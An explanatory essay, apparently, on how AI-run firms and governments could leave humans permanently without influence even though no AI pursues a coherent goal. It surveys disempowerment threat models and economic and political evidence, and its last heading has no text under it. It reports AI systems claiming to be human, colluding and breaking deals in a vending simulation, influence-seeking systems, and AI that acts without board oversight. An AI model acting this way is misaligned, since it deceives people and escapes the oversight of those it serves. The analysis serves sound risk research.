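# Could AI-run economies and institutions keep humans powerless if no AI has a coherent goal?

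## What would it mean for humans to be shut out by a system that has no goal?

In the literature on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that humans in general lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Most accounts of how this could become permanent begin with an AI system, or group of systems, that seeks, gains and keeps power. A smaller body of work, which goes back more than twenty years, describes much the same loss without any such agent. In these accounts, firms, markets and government offices pass to AI one at a time, each for an ordinary reason, until people have no say over any of them.

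*Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a hypothetical battery company. Software designs the cells, robots assemble them, and a management program sets prices and picks suppliers. An automated investment fund owns the shares. The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies of the same kind. The law may still require human officers and, in nearly every country, human directors, as it does in *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum. These officers and directors leave much or all of the work to AI.

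Humans could lose influence over government too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a state where elections continue and politicians formally decide, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Citizens of such a country might live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, but they could not change much about how it was run. They also could not name a culprit, because no person or machine decided that humans should lose their influence. Companies automated because their competitors had, and ministries did so because the new systems were quicker and cheaper.

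### The terms

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot secure even basic needs. They think rapid growth could mask the relative kind, since people might be richer than ever. As a cultural example, they cite many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now produce more elaborate traditional work than before and whose tribes have closer ties with one another, but who remain marginal within modern states. Absolute disempowerment could follow if automated firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if human spending became so small a part of the economy that nobody maintained the supply chains people need to live.

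*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had already drawn a similar distinction. Beings that lose out to more competitive ones may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom considered the milder outcome a disaster too, because of what the lost resources could have been used for. He also doubted that the losers could protect their property from stronger rivals in the long run. If he is right, relative disempowerment may only be a stage on the way to absolute disempowerment.

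Disempowerment is permanent when humans have no realistic way to regain influence, even if they survive and prosper. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it along these lines in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but caution that handing decisions to machines does not by itself meet the definition, because people may keep effective rights to decide, the option to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could no longer regain influence through any of these.

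A coherent goal is a single aim that guides what a system does across situations and over time. A program that sets a retailer's prices to raise the retailer's profit margin has a narrow task. It would have a coherent goal if it also pursued that margin for years in very different settings, such as by lobbying a regulator or preventing its own replacement.

Under goal-less control, AI-run organisations decide what happens, but no system or group among them pursues a stable overall goal. The parts may still have narrow tasks. A coherent controller, by contrast, is a single agent, or a group acting as one, that holds power and uses it for a stable goal. Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, is a similar but broader concept because it does not require a stable goal. His examples include a democratic world government, which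 could change its goals at every election.

### Three ways to lack a coherent goal

"No coherent goal" could describe several different worlds. In one, each AI system is erratic and pursues different things in different settings. An economy of such systems would probably still need people, at least to catch mistakes, so at first glance erratic AI is a reason to expect humans to keep some leverage.

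In another reading, every system does its narrow task well, but no system represents an overall aim and the tasks don't add up to one. One program raises a firm's margin, another shortens delivery times, and a third finds unpaid tax. No single system has to be flawed for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societal systems can drift away from human interests even while each AI successfully follows the goals its local users specified. An inspector who checked every program against its instructions could pass them all. This makes it the hardest of the three readings for safety research that examines one system at a time. It is also the reading that most writing on the subject discusses.

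A system may also have a goal at any given moment but gradually move away from the one it started with, which is called goal drift. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers how competition could cause this. For example, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve to be more committed to their work and lose aims that brought no advantage. If somebody later managed to halt the competition and choose a direction, the values behind that choice would be a product of the competition. Whether such a world has a coherent goal depends on the timescale, since an observer might find a clear aim in any single year but none that lasts over a few centuries.

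Control by a system with no goal can be hard to distinguish from control by a coherent agent. One extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues consider is a state apparatus that works for its own persistence and power, with little regard for the people under it. If it did so reliably and in every situation, it would have something close to a coherent goal, even though nobody had given it one. Some of what the literature presents as disempowerment without a power-seeker may therefore involve one.

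### How the idea developed

Bostrom worried more about values than about power. He argued that competition could gradually remove everything people care about without any sudden catastrophe. For example, minds running on computers might hand over one mental function after another to cheaper specialised modules. AI played only a secondary role in his argument.

Alexander applied the idea to companies rather than minds. Each replacement in the battery firm makes sense for its profits, and each removes someone who had their own reason to take part: an inventor who believed in progress, workers with families, a chief executive who wanted a yacht. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would more likely transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He also saw a problem with the story itself. Companies exist to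 satisfy human demand, even if indirectly, and he could see humans being left out only by accident.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) supplied a missing account of how well-meant delegation to AI goes wrong. Machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure over short periods than goals that are not. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to raise somebody's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions that hand their work to such systems will therefore pursue the measurable stand-in. For a time, people can correct the measures. As the systems grow more complex, machines take over the correcting too, through trial and error, and large attempts at reform eventually come into conflict with millions of optimising systems with simple targets. Christiano, an AI researcher, calls this "going out with a whimper"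 and expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the second half of his essay, training also produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. These can come to dominate the world of measurable targets and cause a much worse loss of control. So in one of the best-known descriptions of goal-less control, that control might not stay goal-less.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the outcome a place among existential catastrophes. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world where civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. Lock-in, here and elsewhere, means a state of affairs that is very likely to last for an extremely long time once the world has reached it. Ord divides such dystopias by how many of those living under them want them, and *Dystopia*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's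 wiki, sets out the three types:

- An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual example.
- A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want, although it lacks most of what makes a future valuable.
- An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. It persists because what is rational for each person is bad for all of them together.

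The entry illustrates the undesired type with a thought experiment from Alexander. Everyone in a society must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but it continues because nobody can safely be the first to stop.

Whether anyone wants an arrangement is a separate question from whether anything in it has a coherent goal. Goal-less control therefore matches the undesired type of dystopia only loosely, as does rule by a coherent controller with the enforced type. The wiki entry lists Bostrom's story of outsourced minds under desired dystopias, and people who are rich and well entertained might be content with an economy they cannot influence.

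*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) shifts the focus from individual agents to agent-agnostic processes, which tend to produce the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even though leaders and followers change places along the way and someone wanders off and catches up. He then describes automated companies that come to trade mainly with one another. The story has three versions, which differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and in how banks and governments respond, but all three end with humans excluded and then extinct. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies will not be enough. Because he wrote all three versions to end the same way, they illustrate what it would mean for the process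 to be robust but cannot establish that it is.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues put these pieces into the fullest argument so far. It consists of six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what humans want. Nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought in order to function at all.
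3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. Economic power, for instance, can buy favourable regulation, which brings more economic power.
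6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, humans become disempowered. At the extreme they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

Present-day figures give some support to the premise about dependence. Payments for labour have stayed near 60% of US gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it, so people are on both sides of most transactions. But these figures come from an economy that needs people, so they are limited evidence about the one in the argument, which does not. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the influence people have through being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has been able to test how much it matters.

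Much depends on whether explicit control, such as voting, could survive alone. A citizen's vote does not legally depend on having a job, so voters might still steer an automated economy through the state. Kulveit and colleagues answer that states became responsive to their populations largely because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People who relied on the state to redistribute the gains from AI would then depend more on a government that needed them less. This seems to be a serious reply, but it shows only that governments would have less incentive to respect votes, not that votes would stop counting.

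Kulveit and colleagues write in their abstract that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". Their summary calls the disempowerment global and permanent, while their conclusion says only that it could leave humanity unable to recover. Their main reason for pessimism is that the economy, culture and the state, which people normally use to correct one another, would be failing together. They contrast their scenario with a sudden AI takeover, but only in how humans lose control. They do not ask whether exclusion without a ruler would last longer than rule by one agent with a fixed goal.

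### Two durations

Humans could remain shut out even if each particular arrangement of automated firms and agencies is short-lived. Companies fail, one generation of AI systems replaces another, and states change their constitutions or break up, but none of this brings people back if the successors also run without them.

Assadi discusses a similar case from history, in which farming displaced foraging. Farming societies could feed more people from the same land than foragers could, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people probably would not have chosen the change. The industrial revolution later transformed the farming civilisations, but foraging did not return as the way most people live. The parallel is imperfect because many foragers survived the loss of their way of life by taking up farming,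 and it is far from obvious that humans could join an AI-run economy on similar terms.

Human exclusion can last far longer than any one arrangement that maintains it. Suppose, for illustration, that each arrangement has a constant 2% chance of ending in any year, so it lasts 50 years on average. Suppose also that only one ending in a hundred gives people their influence back, while the rest lead to another arrangement without them. Exclusion then has a 0.02% chance of ending in any year and lasts 5,000 years on average, through about a hundred arrangements. A coherent controller could last many times longer than any one of those arrangements and still keep humans out for less time, if its fall gave them a good chance of returning.

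## How could an AI-run economy keep going without human workers or customers?

An AI-run economy could exclude people for long only if it could keep going without their work and spending. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the most detailed account of how firms might get to that point, through a network of automated companies that Critch calls the production web.

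### The production web

It starts with rival technology companies selling ordinary management software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even handle some conflicts between colleagues. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

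In Critch's scenario, companies that have automated most of their decisions begin to trade with one another because they can negotiate faster and handle more deals at once. This happens first in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything given raw materials, electricity, a site and a few 3D printers. Together these firms can supply everything they need without any company outside the network. One of them then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

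Meanwhile, human supervision falls behind. Banks with human managers are too slow for the new firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so competition authorities that judge companies by their effect on consumers cannot show any harm. In another version, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, while stricter countries follow or lose importance. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the same facilities for their basic needs. A government that wanted to close the network would have to fight the companies and everyone who relied on them.

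Competition drives each step, whichever firm takes it. For this scenario to happen, the firms must also be able to supply all their own materials and machines, and companies that begin with human owners must stop working for those owners. Economists have studied a version of the first condition, mostly by assuming that machines can do the work and exploring the consequences.

### Output without workers

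*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that people know how to get every kind of valuable work done with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, can stay at the same level without limiting growth. Under his assumptions, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, because growth would stall if some of it depended on a fixed number of people. Some supplementary work may stay with humans.

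In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce everything human workers do, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. Before AGI, producing much required both people and machines. In this equation their contributions are added together, so if every worker stopped working, output would fall by A × H and the rest of the economy would keep running.

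A worker earns the value of the compute needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero because compute is costly, but they no longer rise with the economy. Labour's share of income is at most H / (Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace all human labour and Q is the total compute available. This limit shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and a possible 10^54 for all the world's computers in the very long run. With eight billion people, labour would then receive less than one part in 10^26 of all income.

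Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If some of them set up a zone without AGI and worked as before, they would earn their old wages there, so in an efficient market they must earn at least that much outside it. As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, such as land or minerals, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

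The results in Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look worse for workers. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and let the range of tasks that machines can do widen over time. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines makes the remaining human work scarcer by comparison, which pushes wages up. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%, before automation is complete. Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

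| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, and output grows about 2% a year |
| Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; output ends up growing 18% a year |
| Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| A rapid burst, with a long tail of harder tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

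Wages don't have to collapse if there are always tasks that only people can do and automation is slow enough for investment to keep pace. Reserving enough jobs for humans, such as judges and priests, would have a similar effect.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages peak under partial automation, then collapse under full automation to what they would be with no automation. Restrepo likewise uses an economy without compute as the baseline. Today's workers already benefit from a good deal of automation, so neither result guarantees that full automation would leave them better off. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this point in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo.

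They also doubt that growth could continue despite the scarcity of materials such as rare earths. Scarcity of this kind is bad for growth, but it doesn't protect workers. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply to their slowest scenario, wages peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years labour was no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks always needed people.

The cost of automation might protect workers for longer. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, human labour would remain worth employing for decades even if that cost halved every year. This suggests a slow transition more than one that never finishes.

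### Who would buy the output?

Automated firms could still have customers if nobody earned much from work, because investment is demand too. A steelworks can sell to a robot maker, which sells robots to a mine, which sells ore to the steelworks, so each has a paying customer even though no household buys anything. Alexander had doubts about his own story over a similar concern about who the customers would be.

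Korinek and Suh's model shows how large this kind of demand could be. Whatever people don't consume becomes new capital. After full automation, capital eventually grows each year by

growth = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that goes into investment, A is now the output from one unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5 and d at 0.1 for illustration. The household in their model chooses to invest 56% of output, which gives growth of 18% a year. If it consumed nothing, s would be 1 and the economy would grow by 40% a year.

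The equation shows that an economy without consumers is arithmetically possible, but not why anyone would run one. In Korinek and Suh's model, the household owns all the capital and invests so that it can consume more later. Firms that invested forever without anyone eventually benefiting would need a different motive, or just a standing rule to reinvest their earnings. The transition could also be difficult, because most firms today sell to consumers or supply other firms that do. A sudden collapse in wages could cause a long slump before investment replaced the lost consumer spending.

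### How the human share could shrink

Suppose that humans own 90% of all wealth and that their wealth grows by 3% a year. Automated firms that reinvest everything and pay nothing to anyone hold the other 10%, which grows by 10% a year. If total wealth starts at 100:

| Year | Human wealth | Firms' wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 395 | 1,174 | 25% |
| 100 | 1,730 | 137,806 | 1.2% |

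The firms overtake people after about 33 years, but people are disempowered only in relative terms. They are 4.4 times as rich after 50 years as they were at the start, and 19 times as rich after 100, so they might not notice anything wrong.

The human share depends on the gap between the two growth rates, so it can fall without the firms growing 10% a year for a century. Such growth is hard to believe, since it would multiply their wealth almost 14,000-fold, and shortages of land or energy would probably slow it down. If both rates were two points lower, the human share would fall slightly faster.

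The gap between humans and firms could come entirely from spending. Humans might earn the same 10% return as the firms but consume 7% of their wealth each year. If they consumed 1% instead, they would still hold 78% of all wealth after a century. From about the 34th year on, they would also consume more each year than they would have at the 7% rate, because they would be much richer.

Ownership matters even more. If people also owned half the shares in the reinvesting firms, and left their profits invested, their share of total wealth would never drop below half. If they owned all the shares, it would stay at 100%, however fast the firms grew.

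### Would the firms still work for their owners?

Christiano made a related objection to Critch. He argued that if each firm's AI faithfully served the shareholders, the firm would still automate everything, join the network and invest as efficiently as its rivals, but the proceeds would belong to its owners. Competition might force firms to produce efficiently, but it would not determine what anyone does with the results. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An AI chief executive that foresaw the danger could also warn the board. Christiano therefore suspected that Critch's story relied on AI systems already failing to do what their owners wanted.

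He accepted that competition might do harm in other ways, such as through insecure property rights or a war between blocs that saved at different rates. But he thought preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time.

Critch replied that alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want, comes in degrees, and that tiny shortfalls can add up. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He also described how a board might lose control of an AI that obeyed it. At first the board meets the AI regularly to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down together, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he worried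 about the early period, when firms with no plan except to acquire more resources could quickly outgrow the others.

This reply explains fairly well how owners could stop supervising their companies, but less convincingly how they would stop owning them. A shareholder who no longer understands a company can still vote to replace its management or demand a dividend, and the example above suggests that people who consumed little could keep most of their share for a long time. Christiano seems to have the better case on the narrow question of ownership.

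His case relies on courts and governments to enforce shareholders' claims against the companies that run most of the economy. A rising share price also doesn't necessarily leave shareholders better off, because a company can become more valuable by polluting the air its own investors breathe.

Shareholders are also only some humans. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that wealth could become far more concentrated once machines fully replace workers. In the past, accumulating capital made labour scarcer and raised wages, which limited how far the owners of capital could pull ahead. Without that limit, people who start with more and save more could keep getting further ahead. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to coordinate because capital can move abroad.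 Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns.

Thompson and colleagues add that the shareholders of AI firms might gain overwhelming political power, which would make such policies harder to pass. Most people would then have no influence even though humans still owned everything. A small group of people would hold the power, possibly with a stable goal, so this would not be an example of control without a goal.

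### Companies with no human in charge

The fast-growing firms in the example pay nothing to any human. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, described how existing law could allow something close to this through a limited liability company, a flexible form of business in the United States. Someone sets up the company and writes an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions. The founder, who is the only member, then withdraws. If the agreement allows the company to continue without members, the software effectively controls a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this reading of the law.

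Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, called such companies "algorithmic entities" and thought they would be very hard to prevent. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one jurisdiction's rules by moving to another. LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime at first, where having no human to arrest is an advantage.

No major legal system treats an AI system as a person in its own right, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. These laws alone do not rule out Bayern's route, in which the legal person is the company. Even without that loophole, human control can become a formality if a company's human directors and shareholders approve whatever the software proposes. Critch's boards end up in roughly this position.

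### How well AI runs businesses now

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. At first the shop lost money. Staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then switched to newer models and gave them better tools, such as a display of what the shop had paid for each item. Weekly losses largely stopped, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

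One of the most useful changes was requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. People still had to approve purchases, deliver goods, stack shelves and rescue the models from bad deals. One such deal would have fixed the price of a future onion purchase, which a 1958 US law forbids.

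Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation for comparing models, in which each model runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with inventory, suppliers and daily fees. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs, Futurism reported. Later in 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished a three-model contest with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two results are not directly comparable because the models in the contest ran rival machines.

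Real shops have done worse. Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco. By September 2026, $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to press accounts in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers, while human clerks did the physical work. One clerk sometimes ignored its instructions and said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

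Luna also helped dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna recommended the dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that the café's AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the takings.

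These experiments are small, and a café with so few customers would probably lose money under a human manager too, so they are better evidence about which jobs AI can take over than about profits. In all of them AI does much of the managing while people do the physical work, which fits the version of Critch's story in which AI replaces managers first. But all of these businesses depend on those workers and on human customers, and none is close to being a network that could mine its own ore, make its own chips and repair its own power lines.

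That missing physical work matters because of what Restrepo calls bottlenecks. An economy could automate 99% of its tasks and still depend on the people who did the rest, if growth or even basic upkeep required that work. Those people might be few, and Restrepo expects them to earn large temporary premiums. They could also halt production by refusing to work, until machines could do their jobs.

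## How could automated government leave people without influence when nobody intends it?

People have similar influence over governments, because governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even keeping order depends on most people complying without coercion. Autocracies depend on their people too. Those in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies after about two generations.

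### What automation would remove

A government that depends on taxes from workers and shoppers has a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. If AI firms produced most of a country's output, taxes on those firms could fund the government, and it would lose little revenue if schools or hospitals got worse.

A government that depends on soldiers and police cannot treat them, or the groups it recruits them from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both limits on its power, provided the machines obeyed.

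Officials have some discretion in how they apply laws. An official who notices that a rule gives an absurd result can make an exception, or at least complain to a superior. Software that applied the rule to everyone alike could reduce petty corruption, which Kulveit and colleagues accept as a real benefit, but it would also remove the official who might have noticed the absurd result.

States also rely on ordinary people to file honest tax returns and follow regulations when nobody is checking, because checking everyone would take far too many human inspectors. Automation might make it affordable to check every account and payment, and a government would then need its citizens' goodwill less.

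People could lose influence this way even if elections continue. Suppose voters elect a party that promises simpler and more generous benefits. The AI systems that advise its ministers might make the plan look unworkable, and the ministers may have no staff who can check the advice without consulting another AI system. If the ministers then settle for a slight variation on the old policy, the vote will have had little effect on benefits.

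Politicians would still have to compete for votes, and AI could help voters as well as ministers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with automated decisions.

### What oil states show

Nobody has yet observed a state funded by AI revenue, but political scientists have long studied rentier states, which get much of their income from abroad, usually by selling oil or minerals. Only a small part of the population works to produce that income. In theory, such a government can tax lightly and spend generously, so its citizens have less reason to demand a say. It can also afford larger security forces.

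In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the country's fuel exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He controlled for other influences, including income, religion and the country's own earlier score. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did would by itself lower a country's score by about 1.5 points.

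Oil did more damage to democracy in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers oil and exports $10 billion of it each year. If the average income was $800 a year, his model predicted that the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 within five years, compared with 0.16 if the average income was $8,000. Farm exports had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many more people and most of the proceeds go to private producers.

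Countries with oil may differ from other countries in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, that could explain the result. Researchers can largely rule this out by comparing each country only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, assembling data going back to 1800 to follow countries as their resource income rose and fell. They found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. They classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant states as helped or unaffected and eight as possibly harmed.

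Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments took the profits by nationalising the industry or renegotiating their contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the producers' rate.

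This difference remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects. The result held whichever year from 1982 to 1990 they used to divide the data, so it did not depend on choosing a convenient one. They also pointed out that the count of 53 states had no comparison group. Many oil states had become more democratic, but they had made much less progress than states without oil.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries where oil production peaked and then declined for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Government revenue began to fall within about a year, while elections became more competitive and protests for democracy more common. This is roughly what the theory predicts when oil revenue falls, although these countries remained much less democratic than those without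 oil.

Other researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that oil had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and saw signs of harm when they did not account for the democratic institutions a country already had. Ross's 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concluded that oil makes autocracies last longer, but that studies of its effect on existing democracies have mixed results.

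If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it would probably make a dictatorship harder to remove. There is much less evidence that it would weaken an established democracy. Norway's fuel exports were worth over 13% of its economy in 1995, and it remained democratic. The effect would also depend heavily on who received the money. If AI companies kept most of the profits, as oil companies once did, the state would still need its other taxpayers, though it might become very attentive to the companies.

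The comparison with oil could easily understate the danger. Oil states may not need much tax from their citizens, but they still need human soldiers and officials. A highly automated state would need fewer of both. Income from AI also might not run out as oil does, so the recovery that Andersen and colleagues found might never begin.

However, the rulers of many oil states spend the money to stay in power. These studies therefore help explain how citizens lose leverage, but they are weaker evidence about a government in which nobody is trying to keep citizens out.

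### Robodebt

Two welfare scandals come closer to that situation. In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that required only simple arithmetic, not AI, to recover overpaid benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a computer took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and it demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

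Many people on benefits have irregular work, so the calculation was often wrong. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation would show A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she received benefits.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. The government collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some of those affected went without food, and some took their own lives.

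By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of the averaging. The responsible department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with how it ran. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. About four-fifths of its 1.15 million reviews came after the start of 2017, based on figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

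Some people challenged their debts before a tribunal and won. The department neither appealed these rulings nor accepted their reasoning, according to a Canberra Times report on the findings of a later public inquiry. An appeal would have moved the cases to a higher tier of the tribunal, where they would have become public. Because it did not appeal, the department could lose a case and keep using the same method for everyone else.

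Some officials also hid what they knew. Legal advice from 2014 had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department while preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. Robodebt was meant to recover money and not to hurt anyone, but its survival was not simply an accident of automation.

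The scheme ended through the courts. In a case about Deanna Amato's debt, the government accepted that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt, as BTW Media recounts. The government's Solicitor-General had advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law. That November, the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and in 2020 it agreed to cancel the existing ones. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, by which time the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (The New Daily, 2026).

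### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A similar affair in the Netherlands lasted longer and involved machine learning. The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, or made them repay far more than any mistake justified. Under its "all or nothing" rule, a parent who could not document part of the costs, or who paid slightly too little of their own share, could have to repay the whole year's allowance. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

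From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. A nationality other than Dutch could raise the score. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show what had produced the score. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at around 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no clear answer. Those who went to court usually lost, because the country's highest court for such cases accepted the "all or nothing" rule until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how the authority had treated more than 200 families. That year one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate them, but it did not do so for years.

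A few lawyers and members of parliament, along with journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first in the March election and he stayed in office.

### Why the schemes lasted, and why they ended

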